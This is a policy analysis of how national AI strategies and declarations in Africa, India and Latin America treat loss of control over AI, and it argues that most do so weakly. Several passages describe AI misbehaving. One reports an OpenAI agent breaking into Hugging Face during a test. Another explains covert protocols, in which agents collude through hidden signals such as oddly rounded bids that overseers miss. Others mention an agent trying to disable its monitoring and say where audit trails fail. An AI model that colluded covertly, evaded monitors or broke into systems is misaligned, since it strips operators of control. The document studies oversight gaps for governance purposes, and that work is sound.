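Several bills would create a regulator, and the number of competing versions may partly explain the delay. One, in the Senate since February 2025, would set up a National AI Commission. Another, in the House of Representatives since October 2024, combines four earlier proposals and would set up a National AI Regulatory Authority. *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that legislators had consolidated the bills of 2021 to 2024 for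 a second reading by December 2024. A third bill, from October 2025, would regulate how companies develop and deploy AI.

Buza and Taha note that none of the full texts of these bills is public, so Nigerians can't yet tell whether any of them covers loss of control. An abstract of the National Assembly's *A Bill for an Act to Provide for the Governance, Regulation, Development* (2025) gives "safe, ethical, and rights-respecting" AI as the bill's aim and ties that aim to the fundamental rights in Nigeria's constitution.

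A broader bill on the digital economy has attracted more excitement. In January 2026, The Unknown Nigeria Blog's *Nigeria moves to pass Africa's first economy-wide AI law* (2026) predicted that the Assembly would approve it by the end of March, replacing voluntary guidelines with enforceable rules. The bill was still before the Assembly in July 2026, and the last step Buza and Taha record is its first reading in July 2024. It would allow regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under supervision.

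Some of Nigeria's ordinary rules already do more than the strategy. Since September 2025, a directive under the Data Protection Act has required organisations that process personal data with AI to test their tools in low-risk settings, monitor them after deployment, and stop using any tool whose risks they can't adequately reduce. This would apply to a hospital that used an AI agent to manage patient records, for example. The last requirement only works if the hospital can switch the agent off, which it couldn't do in a true loss of control, but the testing and monitoring would catch many lesser problems.

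Federal bodies need approval from the National Information Technology Development Agency, which carries out the ministry's technology policy, to buy AI-enabled systems worth 10 million naira or more. The agency could prevent harm from a dangerous agent by refusing any system without a tested shutdown procedure. However, its officials may not ask about shutdown, and the published strategy contains no guidance on doing so.

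On loss of control, Nigeria gets half a point for naming the risk, though a generous reader might give it a full point, and no points for explaining it. Its proposed risk framework is broad enough to cover loss of control but does not specifically target it. The body that would be responsible is planned but has not been set up.

### Rwanda

Rwanda's National AI Policy is the oldest of the four and is still in force. The government published it in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 and seven months before the Bletchley Park summit. It therefore predates any international agreement on frontier AI, as well as the AU's list of threats.

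Buza and Taha describe two Rwandan institutions. In its policy, the government announced a Presidential Council on AI to give strategic advice to public bodies and companies. The cabinet has also approved a National AI Agency to promote AI development and adoption. Cabinet approval is a stronger sign of progress than an announcement, but it doesn't by itself mean the agency has staff.

Neither institution's described role includes safety. The agency could still take it on, since a body that helps hospitals and ministries adopt AI learns early which systems they are connecting to each other. It would then have to promote AI while sometimes restricting it, and a separate regulator would usually be better placed to impose restrictions. Buza and Taha list no Rwandan AI bill that would create such a regulator.

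Their account covers Rwanda's institutions but not how the policy sorts risks or uses the word "safety", so the first three questions remain open. On the fourth, it shows only that none of the duties it describes involves dealing with loss of control.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's AI policy has gone backwards since 2024, at least on paper. The government developed its August 2024 National AI Policy Framework into the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which drew on 32 submissions about the framework. The cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, and the department published it for comment on 10 April.

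The draft lasted 16 days. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April because its reference list contained "various fictitious sources", according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news service. The news outlet News24 had found that several academic journals in the references did not exist, according to ITWeb. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that the references appeared to be AI-generated.

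A government department had assigned people to check the document about AI, and the cabinet had approved it, but a journalist found the error. The episode raises doubts about human oversight, although nobody lost control of an AI system.

The cabinet did not approve the withdrawal until June, when it did so to let the department rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal official. In September Malatsi promised a new draft by March, as Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. The draft is due to reach the cabinet by then, and the public can comment only afterwards, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

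Parliament has seen no more of the redraft than the public has. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the officials rewriting the policy told the communications committee they had no mandate to brief it. Members are now considering whether South Africa needs a dedicated AI Act. For now, the 2024 framework is the government's latest standing text.

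### What the South African draft contained

The withdrawn draft still shows the department's views in early 2026, although the department called it a work in progress that indicated "current thinking". The draft sorted risks by level. The government would first publish draft rules for "unacceptable" risks, then regulate high-risk uses, and then deal with medium and low risks. The European Union's AI Act has a similar structure. The first stage was scheduled for the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the department published the draft.

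Ranking AI systems by use works well for tools such as software that screens job applicants, where officials can see in advance who might be harmed and how. It works less well for general-purpose agents. OpenAI intended the agent that broke into Hugging Face only to take a test, so an official who knew only its intended use would have had trouble categorizing it correctly.

The foreword emphasises fairness, bias, data sovereignty and the need to redress South Africa's historical inequalities. It also promises "intergenerational equity", so that AI serves "current and future generations". The department linked this idea to innovation and well-being, not to survival, although people who worry about human extinction often appeal to future generations too. The department's definition of AI mentions systems that make decisions autonomously and physical forms such as autonomous weapons. Neither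 the foreword nor the background chapter raises the possibility that operators could lose control of such a system.

The department listed, by section number, the constitutional rights that nobody may use AI to violate, but oddly left out section 11, the right to life. Section 11 appears in the next sentence, among further rights that AI may help to advance, along with section 13, which forbids slavery and forced labour. The omission was most likely a slip, and it would have had no legal effect, because the constitution protects life whatever an AI policy contains. But if the department had been considering catastrophic risk, it would hardly have left out the right to life.

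The draft was much stronger on institutions. McLeod (2026), in *South Africa's draft AI policy is a bureaucrat's dream*, counted seven new ones. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Communications and Digital Technologies closes consultation* lists five of them: a national commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson's office and a national AI safety institute. The other two were an AI-powered monitoring centre and an insurance fund modelled on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, according to daily.dev's summary of McLeod's article.

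The safety institute sets this draft apart, since Buza and Taha list no such body for Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda. An institute that tested models could have checked whether an agent obeyed an instruction to stop. The insurance fund would presumably have paid people whom AI had harmed. That would help after a car crash or a wrongful loan refusal, but no national fund could compensate for a catastrophe.

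None of the seven institutions exists. Even before the withdrawal, the department planned only to begin designing them and seek funding in 2026/27. The new draft may restore the safety institute, or drop it in response to complaints about bureaucracy.

### Loss of control in the four texts

The table applies the four questions to only loss of control. For South Africa, it uses the withdrawn draft because that is the government's most recent published thinking.

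| Text | Passages compared | Named? | Explained? | Measure? | Body responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2025 strategy | Introduction, definitions and list of concerns | No | No | No | No; the AI Bill would create a commissioner |
| Nigeria, 2024 draft | Risk chapter and plans for ethics and governance | Partly, as "Existential Risks" and "Goal alignment risk" | No | Partly, through a general risk framework | Proposed regulator, not yet set up |
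| Rwanda, 2023 policy | Institutions, as Buza and Taha describe them | Open | Open | Open | None with a described safety role |
| South Africa, withdrawn 2026 draft | Foreword, background and proposed bodies | No | No | Possibly, through a safety institute | Proposed institute, withdrawn |

Publication dates explain little of the differences between these strategies. Nigeria's August 2024 draft mentions existential risk, but Kenya's list of concerns, from seven months later, does not. South Africa's draft is the newest and came after AI agents had become far more capable, yet its opening chapters are about inequality and rights.

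How each team worked fits the pattern better. Nigeria's drafters collected other organisations' lists of risks, and by 2024 such lists often included existential risk, so the drafters included it too. That would also explain why they named it without discussing it. Kenya's team asked Kenyans about their worries, and few people at a county town hall would have had reason to raise an AI agent that ignores its operators when they could see automation threatening their jobs. South Africa's department started from the constitution and the country's history of exclusion.

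Foreign advisers had less influence on Kenya's strategy than one might expect. The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* acknowledges support from the German development ministry, the European Union, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The UK government's *Frontier AI* paper covered loss of control, but the Kenyan strategy's eight concerns do not include it. This may be because the British support came from the ministry responsible for development aid, while a different department led the work on frontier AI.

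In Nigeria the outside influence was more commercial. The 2025 text lists 151 contributors, including seven from Huawei, five each from Meta and Microsoft, and four from UNESCO. None lists an AI safety institute as an employer. The 2024 draft credits the risk figure only to its "authors", so it is unclear who put existential risk on the list or whether anyone at the workshop argued about it.

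## India's AI Governance Guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025, address loss of control more directly than any of the African texts. They list it among six kinds of AI risk, discuss it under its own heading and propose safeguards against it. But the guidelines have no legal force, and the passage on loss of control fills less than one page out of more than sixty.

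### From the draft to the final text

Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A sub-committee wrote a draft, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. In July MeitY appointed a second committee to review them and write the final text.

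Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the second committee. Its ten other members included officials from MeitY and the telecommunications department, a partner in the law firm Trilegal, and a co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT. The guidelines list one member, Kalika Bali, as an adviser to the government's IndiaAI programme. The Press Information Bureau's launch announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), lists her as senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India.

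The January draft proposed a coordination committee of ministries, a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research (2025), a US research institute. The second committee kept the database, turned the coordination committee into an "AI Governance Group", and gave the technical work to an expert committee and the new AI Safety Institute.

The committee seems to have done much of its thinking on risk after January, judging by the dates of its sources. It adapted its principles from a report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank of India committee published in August 2025. Its passage on loss of control cites a report on emergency preparedness for such incidents by the US think tank RAND, dated 30 July 2025.

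The committee's list of risks may include loss of control because of one member, Amlan Mohanty, a non-resident fellow of the government's policy body NITI Aayog. In an April 2025 paper for the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, Mohanty called for a classification of AI uses that considered deliberate misuse, algorithmic discrimination, systemic risks, loss of control, and dangers to national security or the public. The committee's list includes all of these and adds transparency failures, and its endnote points to an earlier paper that Mohanty co-wrote.

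### Seven principles and six risks

The committee calls its principles "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short guiding rules:

- Trust is the Foundation
- People First
- Innovation over Restraint
- Fairness and Equity
- Accountability
- Understandable by Design
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

Under "Innovation over Restraint", the committee puts responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint", but only "all other things being equal". Read strictly, this is only a tie-breaker, so a regulator who sees a serious danger in a product remains free to restrain it. In practice, the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants restraint, and that burden is hard to meet when a danger is severe but uncertain. The key takeaways in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer published in February, give innovation priority over restraint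 and omit the condition that other things be equal.

Two other principles, by contrast, call for safeguards. Under "People First", humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible". Under "Safety, Resilience and Sustainability", developers should build systems that detect anomalies and give early warnings, though this principle also covers energy use and a preference for smaller models. In the foreword, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, gives a practical reason to care about safety, writing that without it, societal and systemic risks might slow the adoption of AI.

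The six categories of risk are:

1. malicious uses
2. bias and discrimination
3. transparency failures
4. systemic risks
5. loss of control
6. national security

The committee places deliberate misuse under malicious uses and national security. It uses "systemic risks" in the economic sense, to mean disruption to the supply of AI caused by concentrated markets, unstable geopolitics or changing regulation.

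Loss of control is the only one of the six listed risks without an example. The full entry reads: "Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety." It does not explain how loss of control might happen.

The ten-point summary of India's approach at the front of the guidelines leaves out loss of control. Its point on risk lists the other five of the six categories: malicious use, algorithmic discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. The list is close in wording and order to Mohanty's list for CeRAI, except that it adds transparency and drops loss of control. The omission may be an oversight, or someone may have thought the subject too speculative for the pages that ministers read. The action plan and the advice to industry, which come later in the guidelines, also have no item on loss of control.

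### The two passages

The earlier passage is under "Foresight on AI governance" in the chapter on policy and regulation. The committee says that highly autonomous AI agents can now direct their own actions and work with other agents, which may require India to rethink how it governs AI. It warns that advanced systems "may create covert protocols" or collaborate in ways that worsen security problems, spread disinformation and cause a "disruptive loss of control".

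A covert protocol is a way for AI systems to exchange information that the people watching them don't notice or can't read. Suppose two electricity companies each used an agent to buy and sell power. The agents might learn to signal a willingness to keep prices high by rounding their bids in an odd way. Neither company would have told its agent to do this, and a manager who read the bids would see only numbers. This collusion would be far from catastrophic, but if agents running a grid had the same kind of hidden channel, the operators could be unable to tell what the agents were about to do.

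To address covert protocols, the committee says governance frameworks must include monitoring standards, audit trails and human checks at critical decision points. It discusses these more fully in the risk chapter, under "Mitigating Loss of Control". There it attributes the risk generally to the fact that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict, and proposes three kinds of safeguard.

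The committee says a person should be able to review, override or add to an AI system's output on important decisions before it causes harm. Some systems, such as high-speed algorithmic trading, act too fast for that, so the committee suggests circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. In a stock market, a circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices fall past a set level. The committee also says operators should monitor and test their systems regularly, keep audit trails and have a procedure for reporting problems, "especially in critical sectors".

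This is the best result so far on the four questions. The committee clearly names loss of control and proposes measures that an engineer could build. It explains the risk less well. The warning about covert protocols illustrates only one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set, the capability to undermine human control. The committee doesn't discuss why a system would be inclined to use that capability, and "hard to predict" also describes a lot of ordinary software.

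The guidelines are weakest on responsibility. The committee generally wants existing regulators to enforce the law in their own sectors and the AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise, but it gives nobody the specific job of preventing or handling a loss of control. Its illustrative table of institutions includes regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health, but none for electricity, even though the committee names energy grids and nuclear plants as critical infrastructure when discussing incidents.

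### Whether the safeguards fit the danger

All three safeguards are sensible, and each would stop some failures and miss others.

| Safeguard | A case it suits | A case it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human review at critical decision points | An agent proposes to disconnect a substation | Many small actions that add up to serious harm, none of which anyone marked as critical |
| Circuit breakers | A trading program loses more than a set amount in a minute | Harm that doesn't show up in any number the operator tracks |
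| Audit trails | Investigators work out which agent sent a faulty order | Agents that hide their coordination in messages that look normal |

The last row matters most because covert coordination is the committee's own example of the danger. Logging every message helps only if someone can understand the messages. Monitoring would therefore have to include tools that look for hidden patterns. These tools are still being researched, and the committee does not propose any research on them.

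The safeguards also work only while people can still override the system. A reviewer with a working "reject" button is a good way to keep that ability, but the committee recommends little for anyone who has already lost it. It doesn't ask operators to keep a manual fallback, rehearse a shutdown or agree in advance whom to call. This is a little surprising, since the endnotes cite a RAND report on emergency preparedness and response.

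The Hugging Face break-in is a useful case to test the list against. OpenAI had human review in place, but the reviewers made the wrong decision. The guidelines would hardly have applied anyway, because the agent was running in a developer's own test, outside the critical sectors where the committee most wants safeguards.

### Developers and the annexes

That gap follows from India's general choice to govern the uses of AI through sector regulators, "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself", as the committee explains in the ten-point overview. Responsibility for safeguards against loss of control therefore falls mainly on the bank, hospital or utility that deploys a system. These organisations can decide what to connect an agent to, which offers real protection, but they can't see how a developer in California or Hangzhou trained the model or how the model behaved in tests.

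The committee's advice to industry applies to anyone "developing or deploying AI systems in India". The committee asks them to obey Indian law, adopt voluntary measures, set up a way for people to complain and publish transparency reports on the risk of harm to individuals and society. A frontier developer could include its tests for dangerous capabilities in such a report, but the committee doesn't ask for them. In its chapter on accountability, it mentions red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) only as one of the things a firm might choose to publish.

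The six annexes place no duty on frontier developers either. The closest item is in a table of voluntary frameworks, where the committee cites the G7's code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems as an example of a collective pledge. Another annex lists 26 published technical standards and five under development. Several cover risk management, robustness or functional safety, so they could help an operator keep a system within limits. Judging by their titles, none is a test of whether a model can help build a weapon or evade its overseers.

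In the annex on foreign rules, the committee says the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk applications. The annex omits the Act's separate treatment of the most capable models, the part most relevant to an Indian official concerned with frontier risk. The entry for Australia, however, mentions a proposal for mandatory guardrails on general-purpose models.

The committee's main argument against a new law is that existing laws already cover many of AI's risks. It illustrates this with seven harms and the laws that apply to each. The harms include sexual images of children, deepfake impersonation, biased hiring and market manipulation, but not loss of control.

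Some binding rules already cover certain AI incidents. Directions issued in 2022 require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, within six hours and to keep their logs for 180 days. The committee notes that these duties cover AI systems in cloud platforms, financial technology and critical infrastructure. A company would have to report a break-in to its network by another company's AI agent, but a utility whose own agent ignored instructions without any break-in could argue that no cybersecurity incident had occurred. The African Union's definition of AI safety has the same gap.

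India has some unused influence over its own developers because it could make safety tests a condition of its subsidies for computing power. According to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government had paid out over ₹11 billion in these subsidies, more than 85% of it for Indian generative models. However, the subsidised models are not at the frontier, and Takshashila considers American and Chinese laboratories the leaders in AI reasoning.

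### Evidence of harm that has not happened yet

The committee wants India to have its own framework for assessing AI risks, "based on empirical evidence of harm". It also advises regulators to prioritize "real and present harm" or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being. In an earlier paper for CeRAI, Mohanty had similarly asked for a classification that draws on data, case studies and incidents.

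There are good reasons for the rule. The committee mentions limits on regulators' capacity, and an agency with few AI specialists could waste their time on dangers that never appear. Risk lists from abroad may also fit India badly. Indian data could show, for example, that AI tools misjudge applicants from particular castes or work poorly for speakers of smaller languages, and a framework copied from the EU might miss these problems.

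The rule works badly for a rare and very large harm. Biased loan decisions produce evidence every day, so a regulator can measure them and tighten requirements. A severe loss of control might produce no evidence of harm until it happened, and regulators who waited for such evidence would rate the risk as low until then. The committee compares AI to nuclear energy in the introduction. Nuclear regulators learn from accidents, but they also require calculations and tests for accidents that have never occurred.

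The guidelines recommend horizon-scanning, scenario planning, foresight research and simulation exercises so that policy can adapt to problems before they arrive. Simulating a runaway agent in a power company, for example, could show who would respond. But the committee defers foresight research until India's AI industry "matures", and the action plan, which has no dates, lists horizon-scanning only among its long-term items. The AI Safety Institute does have a forecasting task, but the listed subjects are AI's general impact and issues in online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition.

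The committee uses two definitions of an AI incident, and how much the evidence rule excludes depends on which one applies. The main text uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI incident leads to a specific harm. The glossary defines an AI incident as an event in which a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm". This definition would include near misses, such as an agent that tried to switch off its monitoring and failed. Near misses are likely to be the best evidence about loss of control available before a disaster, so it would help if the database used the glossary's definition.

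### What exists by late 2026

MeitY announced the AI Governance Group on 13 April 2026 under the name AI Governance and Economic Group. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* calls it India's first top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. The committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, with the home and foreign ministries and several regulators as members. Instead, *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, on the government information portal Vikaspedia, lists ten members under the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. They include the chief economic adviser and a representative of the National Security Council's secretariat, but no sector regulator.

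The group has inherited the task of studying AI's emerging risks, which is broad enough to include loss of control. It also has new economic tasks from the government's annual Economic Survey. One is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The "defer" category could be a strong safety tool, since it would let the government keep an AI agent out of a power station until someone had shown how to stop the agent. But the sorting criteria are data, skills, legal frameworks and the labour market's ability to adjust, so an official would have to fit safety under one of those.

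MeitY set up the expert committee on the same day. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists six members: MeitY's secretary as chair; Ravindran; the director of IIT Gandhinagar; and one representative each from the industry bodies NASSCOM, DSCI and MAIT. The guidelines had also called for experts in law and national security. The committee's tasks include advising the group on "new and emerging capabilities of AI". No other Indian body's remit comes as close to tracking frontier models.

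India's AI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for computing power, data, skills and Indian models. According to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, the institute has a hub-and-spoke structure in which universities, startups, companies and government bodies work with a small centre. Under the guidelines, it would test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India among the world's AI safety institutes.

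The institute's published agenda is mostly about fairness and privacy. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* reported in July 2025 that the institute would lead research on auditing tools, bias mitigation and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). By then the mission had chosen eight projects on privacy, explainability and governance. In October it picked five more from over 400 proposals, with work on resilience testing and bias audits (Press Information Bureau, 2025). There is no sign that the institute has published a test of a frontier model or a study of loss of control.

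Its budget is hard to determine because the national budget has a single line for the whole mission. Takshashila reports that the government cut that line for 2025–26 from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and set it at ₹10 billion for 2026–27. With the small sum spent in 2024–25, this comes to about 18% of the ₹103 billion promised over five years. Computing power gets the largest share of the total allocation, at over 40%, and Takshashila concludes that the mission's other parts are getting little funding.

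The incident database still seems to be a plan. The committee planned groundwork for the short term and operation for the medium term, and MeitY has not announced a launch. The design encourages organisations to report their own incidents confidentially and without fear of penalties. This should bring in more reports than a punitive system would, although a company could still choose not to report an embarrassing incident involving its AI agent. The telecommunications department's engineering centre has drafted a standard format for incident records in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure, so at least one sector could start early.

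### Towards a law

In November 2025 the committee saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". The government repeated this to parliament on 19 December, in a statement carried in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told members that the guidelines do not permit the unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems, but also that they create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Any restrictions would have to come from existing laws and regulators. Prasada's examples of risk were bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency.

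The position shifted within months. In April 2026, officials said the new governance group would probably push for a single legal framework covering developers of language models (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). The framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, so unlike the guidelines' safeguards, it could cover foreign frontier developers directly. In July, Krishnan said at a cybersecurity event that India "may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

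On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month. The minister called safety the most important point and listed deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users and psychological disorders among the subjects, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The reported subjects did not include loss of control. Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now justified a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that Vaishnaw did not explain the change. The minister also wanted human oversight across AI systems and urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. These could include tests for dangerous capabilities, depending on what "evaluating" covers.

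The paper had not appeared by 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). If that is the real reason, officials are rewriting the paper because of what new models can do, and such evidence would have carried little weight under the guidelines' rule about proven harm.

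## Regional declarations in Latin America and the Caribbean

Since 2023, ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean have agreed four joint texts on AI, in Santiago (October 2023), Cartagena de Indias (August 2024), Montevideo (October 2024) and Santo Domingo (June 2026). The four form one process, since each later text builds on the earlier ones and many of the same governments took part each time. In Santiago and Montevideo, the ministers wrote at length about human rights and inequality but did not mention loss of control over AI. The ministers have agreed to set up only one specialist group for a particular danger, disinformation.

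### Who signed and what they agreed

Twenty countries signed the declaration in Santiago, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). They were Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, led the negotiations. She wanted the region to act as a bloc for the first time in discussing a proposal on AI governance that the United Nations was about to present. A declaration with that purpose has to be acceptable to both Cuba and Brazil, which favours uncontroversial principles.

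The signatories promised to analyse whether they needed new laws. They also set up a working group, led by Chile, that was meant to result in an intergovernmental council on AI.

Seventeen countries signed the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024). Fourteen of them had signed in Santiago, and Curaçao, Guyana and Panama were new. The signatories agreed mainly to exchange knowledge on computing power, education and public services, and to coordinate their positions in international forums. Cuba entered a reservation against a paragraph that thanked international organisations, because some of those organisations do not represent every country in the region. The OECD's policy database entry, *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026), notes that the meeting, unlike the other three, was not a formal UNESCO summit.

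It is less clear which countries backed the Montevideo text. The OECD's policy database lists fifteen, and Argentina, Costa Rica and Guatemala are not among them, but it introduces the list with "include", so the list may be incomplete. Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) reported that twenty countries attended the meeting. The ministers approved a first roadmap, put Uruguay in charge of the working group and decided to meet every year.

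The organisers had scheduled the next summit for 2 and 3 October 2025, according to Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025), but it took place on 25 and 26 June 2026. More than twenty countries agreed on the Santo Domingo Declaration and a second roadmap, covering 2026–2027. The Dominican Republic now chairs the working group, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The declaration makes that group a permanent body for coordination, according to the OECD's summary, *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), which does not mention the intergovernmental council.

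### Risk in the Santiago text

The Santiago Declaration says more about risk than the later Cartagena and Montevideo declarations. It mentions AI's "potential threats" without listing any, then says that certain applications endanger human rights. It links these risks to new inequalities and to fear and uncertainty about work, privacy, personal data, democracy and the running of the state. It also warns that AI without proper safeguards can reinforce discrimination and widen the gaps within and between countries, and it calls monitoring AI's effects on workers a priority.

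None of these passages concerns advanced systems. The Spanish text has no term for frontier or general-purpose models and does not distinguish a chatbot from a program that sorts benefit claims. The ministers express hope for "peaceful coexistence with technologies" in a sentence about human well-being and the state's duty to regulate, and nothing around the phrase suggests a worry about machines that act on their own.

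The tenth paragraph is more relevant to frontier risk. The ministers write that many scenarios are still unimagined, as at other moments in the history of technology. They call it an unavoidable duty to anticipate developments using the best available evidence, analyse possible scenarios with scientists and engineers, and inform the public. In the operative part, they add that regulators should be able to intervene before harm occurs, though they want to balance this against innovation.

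The Santiago approach would let a government study the risk of a runaway AI agent before one had caused any damage, whereas India prefers evidence of harm. But the ministers assigned nobody to analyse scenarios, and the first roadmap, a year later, included no such analysis.

The text from the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe also lists principles for public policy, two of which bear on loss of control: "human oversight and decision" and "seguridad y protección" (roughly "safety and security"). *Seguridad* can mean either safety or security. Here it presumably covers more than protection against hackers, which is what the African Union had in mind, because the text lists information security as a separate principle, but the ministers don't explain what else it covers.

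### The researchers' statement

The researchers' Montevideo Declaration, which the Santiago ministers drew on, came days before OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 100 specialists from Latin America and elsewhere signed it at Khipu, a regional AI conference, according to Mediabanco. The signatories did not need approval from any foreign ministry, so they could write what they liked.

They did not use that freedom to raise loss of control, at least in the demands that reached the press. El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023) quotes the opening lines, in which the researchers acknowledge AI's productive potential and the risks of its "unreflective growth". Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, reported that the researchers wanted governments and companies to assess and reduce risks as a basic part of introducing AI. The assessment was meant to catch systems that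 reinforce stereotypes or deepen inequality. The researchers also raised the effect on jobs.

The ministers borrowed the point about stereotypes and inequality from the region's AI specialists, along with the argument that Latin Americans should take part in research and not merely supply raw data and cheap manual labelling. If the specialists had pressed for a passage on systems that escape control, the ministers might have borrowed that too. It is therefore hard to blame the omission entirely on diplomats who knew little about the technology.

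### Cartagena and Montevideo

In Cartagena, ministers asked for "safe" AI in five paragraphs, each time alongside words such as "ethical", "inclusive" and "responsible", without defining the term. The word "risk" does not appear in the commitments on ecosystems and education. In an earlier paragraph, the ministers warn against bias and discrimination.

Cartagena contains the clearest reference to highly capable models in the first three texts. The signatories promised to share good practice on building "general-purpose and advanced models" in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that suit the region's cultures. They treated such models only as desirable. There is a good case for wanting them, since a model trained mostly on English may serve a Paraguayan school badly. But a government that helps to build an advanced model also takes on a developer's responsibilities, such as testing what the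 model can do before releasing it, and the declaration's paragraph on these models doesn't mention testing.

The Montevideo text, from two months later, mentions safety once, where the ministers refer to AI's impacts "in all areas, including ethics, safety and equity". They list safety as something AI affects but set no aim for it. In the same paragraph, they want to reduce the risks of AI, "particularly in the enjoyment of human rights".

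They also write that governance must take account of "current and potential risks" at every stage of an AI system's life, but don't say which risks they mean. "Potential" could cover either an AI agent that nobody can stop or biased welfare software that a ministry has not yet bought. The emphasis on human rights makes the second reading more likely. They don't mention misuse, whether catastrophic or ordinary.

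Neither the Santiago nor the Montevideo text names or explains loss of control. The Santiago principle of human oversight might partly count as a measure against it, since a regulator could use the principle to require a working shutdown procedure. The working group is a standing body, but the roadmap that ministers gave it to carry out does not address loss of control.

### What UNESCO's Recommendation covers

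Most of the process's vocabulary comes from UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 member states adopted in 2021 and apply voluntarily. The opening article of the published edition (2022) limits it to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", so its central fields are education, science, culture, and communication and information. An agency responsible for energy or weapons would probably have started with different dangers.

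Even so, the Recommendation has some firm rules on human control. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it calls on states to ensure that a human can always be held legally liable for an AI system, and that AI systems do not, as a rule, make life-and-death decisions. A hospital that followed the second rule would not let software alone decide to withdraw a patient's treatment. But the rule would not help much if people lost control of an AI system, because it depends on people still choosing which decisions to hand over. UNESCO also warns that AI could challenge human "agency" in the long term, but there it is mainly concerned with how people understand themselves and their dignity.

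The Recommendation addresses large-scale harm in scattered passages. The preamble refers to "potential misuse", and a list of ethical issues includes "dual use", meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as biological research tools. UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) reports an explicit ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which can harm millions of people but are usually carried out by governments. A UNESCO flyer about the Recommendation also mentions people who use AI with malicious intent to "hijack core processes", which comes fairly close to describing an attack on essential systems.

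The Santiago text repeats a long list of the Recommendation's milder principles, including proportionality, avoiding harm and human oversight. The Santiago and Montevideo texts both omit dual use, the two bans and the rule on life-and-death decisions. The drafters could have based a sentence on misuse on the Recommendation's wording, which their governments had already accepted. They may have left it out because governments can agree on a list of principles more easily than on a ban, which would affect some signatories' police forces.

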